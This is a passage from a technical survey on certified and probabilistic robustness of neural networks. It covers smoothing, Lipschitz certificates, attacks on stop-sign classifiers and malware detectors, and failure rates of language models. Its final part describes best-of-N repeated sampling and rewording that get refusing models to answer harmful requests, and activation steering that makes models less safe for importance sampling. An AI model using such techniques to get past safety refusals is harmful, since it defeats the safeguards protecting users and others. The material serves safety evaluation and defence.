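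The loss comes from using only the vote shares, as the linear classifier shows. With equal weights, its ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, exactly the size of the smallest successful attack. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the smallest successful attack has ℓ∞ size 0.5, but the vote shares at x₀ are unchanged, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is still 0.009. The method cannot distinguish the two classifiers, so it has to certify the smaller radius for both.

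Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm the useful information in high-dimensional images. Certifying 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image requires R = 12.2 and, with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ of about 3.2, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. But Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging blocks of 7 × 7 pixels turns the noisy image into a 32 × 32 image with σ = 0.46, about what a CIFAR-10 image needs for the same certificate. Smoothing at this level therefore reduces a detailed photograph to roughly the content of a noisy thumbnail. That is a severe loss when the task is to tell 1,000 categories apart, but it does not get worse as the resolution of the same scene increases.

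### Deterministic certificates

A deterministic verifier leaves the network as it is, whereas smoothing produces a classifier that is harder to attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that complete verification of ReLU networks, which settles every case, is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow extremely fast with the size of the problem. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with many more than 100,000 neuron outputs.

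Developers can avoid the verification problem by building a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the scores can change per unit of distance in the input. If the winning logit exceeds the next one by a margin M, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than M/(L√2) can change the label. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network. A large margin guarantees little robustness if L is also large. Brau and colleagues show a ResNet-56 whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image drops from 10.2 to zero within a distance of 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

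Smoothing uses the same principle. For any f, Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) and Φ⁻¹(p_B(x)) each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The gap between them can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives R again.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the strongest recent networks with deterministic guarantees. Their layers shift parts of the image by one position, take absolute values and multiply by orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths. None of these steps can move two inputs further apart. With extra training images from a generative model, the largest network has a clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (0.42).

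On ImageNet, which is harder, a Lipschitz network with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 0.14, with 57.0% accuracy on clean images. Another network of that size, trained for radius 1, reached 22.4% at that radius, with 41.0% on clean images. That is much better than the 14.2% of an earlier Lipschitz network, but a smoothed ResNet-50 had already reached 37% at radius 1 in 2019. The ResNet-50 figure comes from only 500 images, so it could be off by several points, but not by the roughly 15 points that separate the two networks. Hu and colleagues write that later smoothing methods, which use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification, perform better still. Smoothing therefore remains ahead at large radii on large images, if its running time and small chance of error are acceptable.

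Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unsuitable where security is critical, and say that lowering it requires significantly more noisy images. The arithmetic does not support the second claim. With 100,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.25, lowering the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 0.95 to 0.91, and doubling the number of noisy images restores it.

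Deterministic certificates can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that researchers found flaws in a widely used certifier for Lipschitz networks. It had certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks succeeded within that radius. One common cause of such errors is the power method, an iterative procedure that approaches a layer's Lipschitz constant from below. If the program stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

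Running time is a stronger objection. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, a 2025 paper on networks that label every pixel, compared both kinds of certificate on the same Lipschitz network. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples per image to give the better certificate, which made it about 2,000 times slower.

To avoid the sampling, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the input, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, it reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison reaches 69.8% and 29.2%. The gain of more than 50 points at radius 3.0 calls for caution, because the reported radius guarantees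 the network's actual vote only if the method also bounds the error of the linear approximation.

### Images and text together

Gaussian noise suits pixels because their values can change by small amounts. Smoothing words or categories requires random replacement or deletion because they can't change gradually. Many systems take both kinds of input, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a certificate for an attacker who changes both at once.

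Separate certificates for the text and the image do not cover an attacker who changes both. The same problem occurs with Gaussian noise alone. If the certified radius R is 0.58, an attacker who changes only the left half of an image by 0.5 fails, and so does one who changes only the right half by 0.5. Changing both halves by 0.5 moves the image by 0.71, which is outside the certificate.

Delattre and colleagues apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to the pair. The worst-case f gives the label to the pairs of noisy text and noisy image whose joint probability shrinks most under the attack, adding pairs until their total probability before the attack reaches p_A. With text alone, many noisy versions have the same probability ratio, so there may be no threshold that matches p_A exactly. The Gaussian noise on the image breaks these ties, and a computer can find the threshold by solving one equation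 in one unknown. If the attack leaves the text unchanged, the result is the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

They tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a model that checks whether a combination of text and image is safe. They took 400 cases from a collection of hateful memes, choosing ones where the model flagged the text and image together but neither alone. The attacker may append a few tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text and change the image by a limited ℓ2 distance. On the 100 cases where at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for a certificate that covers the image alone. They could certify 38% of cases at an image radius of 0.5 with three appended tokens, but almost none with five or more. Each case took about 500 seconds on a modern graphics processor.

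The large radii come mostly from the decision rule. The smoothed model flags a pair when more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, instead of more than half. With σ = 1, this low threshold adds 3.9 to the radius that a majority vote would give. Four unsafe votes out of 10,000 are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that a pair is above the threshold. It is hard for an attacker to get an unsafe meme past such a filter, but the filter will also flag any harmless meme that the model misjudges in a few of 10,000 noisy copies.

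## Road signs and malware, and who produces the input

A smoothing certificate covers every change up to a given length, but vandals who deface road signs and people who write malware have no reason to stay within that length. Before choosing a robustness claim, a developer has to work out who or what produces the inputs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out the questions to ask. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations. Nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only within a norm ball, and Gilmer and colleagues found no real attacker who has to work that way.

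### The rules of the game

Their questions treat an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. One is what the attacker wants, which may be any error at all or a particular one, such as a stop sign read as a speed limit. Another is what the attacker knows. Some attackers have the network's weights and training data, while others can only submit inputs and see the labels, perhaps a limited number of times. The permitted actions vary most:

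| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can notice | No realistic case found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks real to an observer | A disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
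| Anything | A fake face held up to a stolen phone |

The threat model also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A defender who moves second can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them, while an attacker who moves second can study the finished network and adapt. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any procedure that does not depend on the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. A spammer who sends the same misspelt words to everyone, whatever filter they use, therefore counts as random nature despite being malicious. The filter's designer can sample those messages and measure how often the filter misses them, as with sensor noise.

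Random nature is no longer a suitable model for a spammer who notices that messages bounce and rewrites them to get past the filter. Several research groups ran into this problem when they built detectors that recognised the output of known attacks, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many of them with attacks that took the detector into account. An attacker's inputs are also not independent of the target network if the attacker practises on a similar one, because similar networks often share errors.

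A well-known MNIST defence by Aleksander Madry and colleagues had withstood every published attack that changed pixels by at most 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues also tested it against attacks that could change the background in any way but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, and the network classified none of the altered images correctly. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries, so roughly 11% of such lines cause an error on a typical image. The lines do not depend on the network, so random nature is enough to cause errors once changes outside the norm ball are allowed.

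In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the network gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences make it easier because they lower accuracy on clean images. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 in the CIFAR-10 comparison mislabels about 16% of clean images, so the attacker needs about six tries on average, compared with about 19 for the ordinary network.

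Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues' view that a network with more errors is easier to attack. He thinks it matters more whether attackers can easily find the errors and repeat them. He recommends choosing a defence by estimating how often an attacker will be present, and cites a comparison in which one defence was worthwhile only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers. Applying the same calculation to the two ResNet-18 networks' accuracies on clean images and under AutoAttack gives a break-even point of about 19%. If a smaller share of images is attacked, the undefended network makes fewer errors overall. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which a bank or a car maker might well dispute.

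### Fog, dirt and other causes that ignore the network

Dirt, fog, low sun and motion blur degrade a camera's view of a road sign independently of the network that processes the image. Robustness to them is best measured by a violation rate, and the difficulty is choosing the input model.

Researchers often test for such causes with common-corruption benchmarks. ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 simulated corruptions, including fog, snow, frost, motion blur and sensor noise, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity. The usual score compares a network's errors on each corruption with those of an older network and gives all 15 the same weight. This is a sensible way to rank networks, but no road has fog, snow and frost in equal shares, so the score is not a network's failure rate with any real camera.

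That rate depends on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs a system receives in use. Suppose a network errs on 50% of foggy images and 10% of clear ones. Its overall error rate is 10.8% where 2% of images are foggy and 22% where 30% are. A developer therefore needs the error rate for each condition, along with local weather records, to calculate the rate for a particular route.

A benchmark also loses value once developers train on its corruptions. Gilmer and colleagues suggest excluding whole families of transformations from training and using them only for testing, which gives some evidence about conditions nobody thought to simulate.

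Uniform noise in a norm ball, the most common input model in this research, resembles none of these conditions. A simple model of fog replaces each pixel value v with 0.7v + 0.3 × 0.8, which mixes the scene with scattered light of brightness 0.8. A dark value of 0.1 becomes 0.31, a change of about 54/255, so the foggy image lies far outside the usual ball of radius 8/255. A ball of radius 54/255 would include the foggy image, but random draws from it would still look nothing like fog. Fog raises the average of a dark 7 × 7 block of pixels by 0.21, whereas the average of 49 independent uniform changes has a standard deviation of only 0.017. Under uniform noise, the block's average change would have to be 12 standard deviations above its mean to brighten the block as much as fog does.

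The choice of input model can decide the result of a test. Suppose 60% of the weights are positive in the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size and a margin of 0.5. If a cloud darkens the whole picture by 12 brightness levels, the score falls by 0.52 and the label flips every time. Independent uniform noise of up to 12 levels on each value flips the label less than once in 10²⁴ draws. The cloud is not an adversary, because it would darken the picture whatever the network was. A tester who reports the noise figure is right to make a claim about random inputs, but has the wrong model of how those inputs vary.

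Norm balls can also exclude harmless changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any of the usual norms.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Some people alter signs to fool a network. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested this attack with black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had full access to two sign classifiers they had built, and designed a pattern to produce a chosen wrong label on average over many photographs taken at different distances and angles, and in different light. They shaped the stickers to look like graffiti or abstract art, which passers-by tend to ignore.

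In the laboratory tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the drive-by tests, they filmed it with a smartphone on a car that approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the network gave the label the attackers wanted.

| Classifier | Accuracy on its test set | Laboratory | Drive-by frames | Label given to the stop sign |
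|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN (US signs) | 91% | 100% | 84.8% | Speed Limit 45 |
| GTSRB-CNN (mostly German signs) | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% | Speed Limit 80 |

LISA-CNN classified the clean sign correctly in every frame of the baseline drive. Another set of stickers, which spelt out "love" and "hate", worked in only 66.67% of the laboratory images.

The experiment was easier for the attacker than a real car would be, because Eykholt and colleagues cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With a rougher random crop, the success rates for the chosen label fell to 70% and 60%, although the networks still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases. A car also needs a detector to find signs in the whole scene before it can classify them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the attack works on detectors, but Eykholt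 and colleagues report that an improved version of their method fooled one called YOLO.

This threat calls for a claim that combines the two standard ones, because the attacker chooses the sticker after studying the network, while distance, angle and light vary independently of the network. The combined claim is that, for every sticker of a permitted size, the network misreads the sign in at most a share ρ of viewing conditions. The 84.8% figure estimates that share for one sticker, and the worst-case sticker may have a higher share. The share matters because a car would probably take a vote over several frames, and a sticker that worked on only one frame in twenty would not change the result.

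### Why not just remove the sign?

Gilmer and colleagues object that the sticker attack takes a lot of effort and expertise, whereas anyone can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which works every time and from every angle. Storms also blow signs down, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

This objection is convincing against certificates for small norm balls, because an attacker who can cover half the sign gains nothing by keeping every pixel within eight brightness levels. It is less convincing against worst-case claims in general. Human drivers notice when a sign is missing, and someone will eventually replace it, but drivers may ignore what looks like graffiti on a sign. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and is easier to deny. A car that finds no sign can also slow down or consult its map, whereas one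 that misreads a sign as "Speed Limit 45" has a definite but false instruction.

The objection still affects how money should be spent. A car that checks its map and watches for crossing traffic is safer when a sign has been blown down, stolen or altered with stickers. A classifier that resists stickers helps only in the last case, and if that resistance makes it less accurate on clean signs, the extra errors may cause more accidents than the stickers would.

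| Cause | Does it depend on the network? | Claim that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt, fog, blur | No | A violation rate under a model of the conditions on the road |
| Ordinary graffiti | No | A violation rate over graffiti found on real signs |
| Stickers designed on the network or a copy of it | Yes | A violation rate over viewing conditions that holds for every permitted sticker |
| Missing sign | No | None about the classifier, since there is no sign in the picture to classify |

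### Noise whose distribution nobody knows

Even for causes in the top row, a developer may not know the distribution. Suppose a sensor adds normally distributed noise to the image of the linear classifier with a margin of 0.5, and the manufacturer knows only that σ lies between 0.05 and 0.2. The violation rate ranges from practically zero at σ = 0.05 to 0.6% at σ = 0.2, so the cautious choice is to report 0.6%.

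Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, turn this caution into a definition, which they first proposed in November 2025. Their measure is the lowest probability of a correct label under any distribution ω in an admissible set P:

NPPR(x) = min over ω in P of P(f(x + ε) = y), with ε drawn from ω,

where y is the true label. (If no distribution reaches the minimum, the definition takes the value that they approach.) If P contains only one distribution, NPPR is ordinary probabilistic robustness. If P contains every distribution on the perturbation set, NPPR is the same as worst-case robustness, since an adversary amounts to a free choice of distribution. In the sensor example, NPPR is 99.4% when P contains the normal distributions with σ up to 0.2, and it drops to zero when P also contains the distribution that always returns the attacker's image. How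 cautious the measure is therefore depends entirely on P.

Wang and colleagues learn P in their experiments rather than building it from sensor measurements. They train a program to generate perturbations from a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several normal distributions. The program enlarges the perturbations to the size of the image and squeezes them into an ℓ∞ ball. Gradient descent adjusts the mixture so that a fixed classifier fails, or comes as close to failing as possible, on its training images. The program then draws perturbations for test images from the learned distribution and counts how often the label stays correct. The table gives results for ResNet-18 at a radius of 16/255, as shares of the images that the network labels correctly without noise.

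| Data set | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.48% | 86.51% | 58.65% | 0.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.17% | 92.26% | 53.20% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the network fails on 3% of uniform perturbations and 24% of those from the learned distribution. A developer who tests only with uniform noise could therefore greatly underestimate the failure rate.

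But the learned distribution differs from random nature because gradient descent fits it to one particular classifier. It behaves like a weak adversary that must choose a source of noise instead of a single image. Wang and colleagues note that real noise can depend on the scene, for example because it grows in dark areas or because blur depends on an object's speed. A camera's noise may, however, depend on the picture without depending on the network. For a claim about sensors, P should contain the distributions that real sensors could produce, and finding those requires measuring sensors.

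The reported figures may also overstate robustness. Wang and colleagues present the measure as an answer to how robust a model is "at least", but their program searches only some of the admissible distributions, so the true minimum may be lower than the reported number. Distributions that may depend on both the image and its label include those that depend on the label alone, so the minimum over them cannot be higher. Yet at a radius of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the program found 76.27% with both, 64.88% with the label alone and 73.25% with neither, so it missed the minimum when the distribution could depend on both. These numbers also contradict Wang and colleagues' conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower estimates.

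The estimate also changes with the network that supplies image features to the program. For ResNet-50 it is 86.81% with its own features and 80.12% with ResNet-18's. ResNet-50 appears about ten points more robust than ResNet-18 when each network uses its own features, but only four points more robust when both use ResNet-18's. Like accuracy under attack, these estimates are best read as upper bounds that a better search might lower.

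### Malware, where the author chooses the file

The author of a malicious program writes every byte of a malware detector's input and can change any of them, as long as the program still works. Nothing like weather alters the input afterward. Most developers of harmless software write their programs without thinking about the detector, so it is reasonable to report a false alarm rate over ordinary software. Claims about missed malware need to cover the worst case, at least against authors who adapt.

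Many malware authors do not adapt to detectors. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies use statistical detectors to catch known malware families from unsophisticated authors or to send suspicious files to the right expert, and often assume that a motivated attacker can evade them. The detection rate on last month's malware measures performance on a fixed distribution, so it shows little about a file that somebody writes next month and tests against the detector.

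Randomly changing bytes is a poor way to test a malware detector. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) randomly corrupted the bytes of test files and gave them to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The network caught 99.26% of the malware with no corruption and 100% with 40% of the bytes corrupted. A tester who counted only missed malware would therefore report a violation rate of zero. But accuracy over all files fell from 98.70% to 65.54%, because the network now flagged about two thirds of the harmless files. Most programs would also stop working long before losing 40% of their bytes, so the test provides very little evidence about files that a malware author would release.

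### A certificate for a number of edits

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) bases its malware certificate on edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. Norm balls do not suit files, because inserting one byte at the start shifts all the others. The attacker in this threat model knows the detector completely and has unlimited computing power, but can make only a limited number of edits.

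The method is a form of randomized smoothing. The program makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability p, and takes a vote among the detector's verdicts on what remains. Deletions alone are enough to cover all three kinds of edit. To see why, suppose that an attacker substitutes r bytes. If the random deletions happen to remove all r of them, what remains is the same as it would have been for the original file. This happens with probability pʳ. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes, and a file with a share μ of votes for "malware" keeps at least

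μ − (1 − pʳ).

With p = 0.995, μ = 0.99 and 100 substitutions, pʳ is 0.606 and the share stays above 59%, so the verdict does not change. Huang and colleagues prove that the same expression holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because pʳ must stay above one half. The last column of the table below shows this limit, calculated from the formula. The other figures are for Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, on which MalConv without smoothing is 98.9% accurate.

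| Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The median is at or near the limit each time, so the vote is almost unanimous for at least half of the files, and only a higher deletion rate would enlarge the certificate. MalConv still works when about 1,250 bytes remain of a 250-kilobyte program, but at 99.9% deletion too little of the program remains. Huang and colleagues' main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. On another collection, VTFeed, smoothing lowered accuracy more, from 98.9% to 86.9% at 99% deletion.

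As with the meme filter, a lower threshold for "malware" enlarges the certificate for malicious files. Huang and colleagues raised the median certificate for these files to 582 bytes without losing accuracy, which by the formula corresponds to flagging a file when about 5% of its copies look malicious. This makes the certificate for harmless files much smaller, but that matters less because few people gain from getting a harmless program flagged.

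To put 128 bytes in perspective, Huang and colleagues ran commercial YARA rules, a common industrial tool for flagging files that contain known patterns, on a sample of programs. In 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so the certificate covers edits that would prevent most of these matches.

The median certified radius, however, is only about 0.06% of file size. Huang and colleagues defend edit distance as a proxy for the effort required by attacks that make many small local changes. But when they ran six published attacks with no limit on edits, four produced files well outside the certified radius. Four of the six attacks still succeeded least often against the smoothed detector, which is encouraging but does not guarantee robustness.

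Larger guarantees have the same problem. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) certifies detectors against inserted content measured as a share of the original file. Certified accuracy falls as the insertion grows and reaches zero when it is as large as the file. *AdaptDel*, a later method from the RS-Del group, does not remove the limit either. It adjusts the deletion rate to each input, and Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) report certified regions with up to 30 orders of magnitude more members on language tasks. For a 10-kilobyte program and a radius of 128 bytes, that increase would add only six or seven edits to the radius, because the number of possible files grows so fast with each edit.

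A certificate can also be wrong. Giri and colleagues convert each file into 2,381 numerical features, set about a fifth of them to zero at random, add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the rest, and calculate the certified radius as σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That formula requires Gaussian noise on every feature. If a detector flags a file only when one feature, currently positive, is at least as large as it is now, it flags about 76% of the noisy copies, so the formula gives a positive radius. But an arbitrarily small reduction in that feature cuts the share to about 4% and flips the verdict. Even a correct radius in feature space would be hard to interpret, because malware authors change programs rather than feature vectors.

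The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the malware that an automatic tool had rewritten, and its performance declined only after Giri and colleagues added random noise to the features. Yet they also conclude that the tool significantly weakens the detector.

### Proofs based on what the author can change

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, drop the limit on perturbation size. They argue that keeping perturbations small makes sense for a picture that a person will look at, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can change as many as necessary. The author is limited instead by the transformations available. Without the source code, for example, an author can easily add sections to a program but cannot easily remove the functions it imports.

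Their defence uses 40 hand-picked features that the available transformations can increase but never decrease, such as the number of sections or imported functions. They train a monotonic classifier on these features, so its suspicion score never falls when a feature rises. The transformations therefore cannot lower a program's score, and a program above the malware threshold is still flagged after any number of transformations. The share of each byte value would not qualify as a feature, because adding other bytes lowers it.

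Gimenez and colleagues tested detectors on 200 malicious files with eight automated attacks. They report detection quality as ROC AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Features | ROC AUC | Files that withstood all attacks | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% | Yes |
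| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% | Yes |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% | No |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% | No |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Several thousand standard ones | 97.5% | 75.0% | No |

The ordinary network and the monotonic ones have the same perfect score under attack, but the ordinary network's score means only that eight attacks, given a minute each, found nothing. The monotonic networks' robustness is proven, but they are much worse at detecting malware. A detector that ranks a malicious file above a harmless one only 69% of the time would miss much of the malware or raise many false alarms. Gimenez and colleagues consider the random forest the best compromise.

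They also prove a converse: any robust detector becomes monotonic after suitable processing of its features, so the low scores may come from the 40 features rather than from monotonicity. To find better features, they train a network whose first layer combines the standard ones so that none of the transformations seen in 1,033 example attacks can lower the result. If a malware author can swap one system function for an equivalent one, the layer can learn to count both together. This network reached an AUC of 93.0%, and 96.0% of files withstood the attacks. Its guarantee covers only transformations whose effects appear in the training examples.

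The hand-made proof has a similar condition, because it assumes that certain features can only rise. A malware author with the source code can remove imported functions and lower those features. Gimenez and colleagues therefore say their guarantee depends on keeping the risk analysis up to date as attackers gain new capabilities.

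## Language models, rare failures and repeated attempts

Adversaries choose some of the inputs to neural networks, such as the bytes of a malware file, while others, such as fog in a camera image, occur regardless of the network. A chat service built on a language model receives both kinds through the same text box. Most prompts come from people with ordinary questions, but some come from people who want an answer the model should refuse. Both groups can send prompts very often.

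A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the service usually draws the next token at random from these probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If the service always takes the most probable token, repeating a prompt gives the same answer. When tokens are drawn at random, a violation rate can be measured over different prompts, over repeated answers to one prompt, or over both.

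### From a rate to a number of failures

Let p be the probability that one attempt produces a failure. N independent attempts all pass without one with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Someone needs about 3/p tries for a 95% chance of at least one failure. The rule of three uses the same relation in reverse, to bound p after N tries without a failure.

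If a model fails on each query independently with probability p = 10⁻⁶, a billion ordinary queries produce about 1,000 failures, with a standard deviation of about 30. One person who makes a million independent attempts to cause a failure succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers for a service with a million queries a day, but approximates the probability of at least one failure by Np, where N is the number of queries, and gets 1. This approximation is accurate only when Np is well below 1. The service averages one failure a day, but about 37% of days have none.

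A violation rate therefore also measures security against an attacker limited to random tries. To keep an attacker with a million tries below a 1% chance of success, p has to be about 10⁻⁸, and by the rule of three a tester needs 300 million answers without a violation to support that. Limiting each account to 1,000 tries lowers the chance at p = 10⁻⁶ to 0.1%, but an attacker who opens a thousand accounts still gets a million tries. The formula gives no bound against an attacker who uses knowledge of the model to search for violations.

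The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies query volume by a failure rate estimated from 90 prompts and 9,000 answers per model. The ratios between models changed when the definition of failure also included gibberish or a missing refusal. The sample is also small for this purpose, since a model with no failures in 9,000 answers could, at 95% confidence, still fail as many as 333,000 times in a billion queries with the same mix of prompts.

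### When the rate differs between prompts

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance of at least one success in n tries, uses a single success rate p, but success rates differ enormously between prompts. Suppose that half of a set of harmful requests succeed on average once in 100 tries and the other half once in a million. The average rate is about 0.5%, so the formula predicts that 99.3% of requests will have succeeded at least once after 1,000 tries each. The true share is about 50%, because nearly all of the first half will have succeeded and almost none of the second half.

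Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 159 harmful requests to several well-known models. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts N, consistent with the formula. Averaged over requests, it fell much more slowly, as a power of N. They proved that this happens exactly when the requests' success rates are concentrated near zero in a particular way. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception because every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

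*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) works out the case where success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N tries shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where a larger α means fewer very hard requests. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many tries cuts the remaining share by a factor of ten. This slow decline is not reassuring if the attacker needs only one of the requests to succeed, because the risk then depends on the easiest one.

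Researchers have also shown that repeated random variation of a prompt raises the chance of failure.

### The same question 10,000 times

Safety tests often sample one answer per prompt. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording, to five models trained to refuse them, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Another model classified each answer as harmful or not.

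| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable tokens only | Requests with at least one in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At this scale, even small errors by the judge matter. A judge that misclassifies one refusal in 10,000 as harmful would flag 63% of requests even if the model never failed. But if the judge errs equally often on every model's refusals, Olmo's 17.9% means that its error rate is at most about 2 in 100,000, which is far too low to produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

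Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without any hostile intent can change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A failure rate estimated from one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate in use, and a worse guide to the failures that someone who tries many wordings will encounter.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation and is still too few to measure failure rates of one in a million. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, as the algorithm of Mangal and colleagues does. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

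Suppose that failures have probability 10⁻⁶ under the original model and 10% under the altered one. Among 1,000 answers from the altered model, about 100 are failures, and each counts as 0.00001 instead of 1. They add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives 10⁻⁶. On real prompts, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, so it tests the method only for failure rates of about one in 10,000 or higher.

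The method's weak point is a kind of failure that the altered model seldom produces. If the example included a second kind of failure, with probability 10⁻⁴ under the original model and 10⁻⁹ under the altered one, a thousand draws would almost certainly miss it, and the estimate would be a hundred times too low. If one draw did produce it, that draw would carry a weight of 100,000 and push the estimate to 100, although a probability cannot exceed 1. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and treats it as the main danger of the method.

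In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without the second one. Their program regularly shifts its sampling effort to half-written answers that seem more likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activations. This is close to multi-level splitting. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise point to methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry that researchers can adapt.

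### Rare outputs with known probabilities

Judging an estimator requires the true rate, which is seldom available. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured it by brute-force sampling on three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The prompt is a string of independently drawn tokens, and the model always returns its most probable next token, so only the prompt is random. The task is to estimate how often the model returns a particular rare token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions and picked tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token with a rate of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in that many inputs, so even its "true" rate is uncertain by about half.

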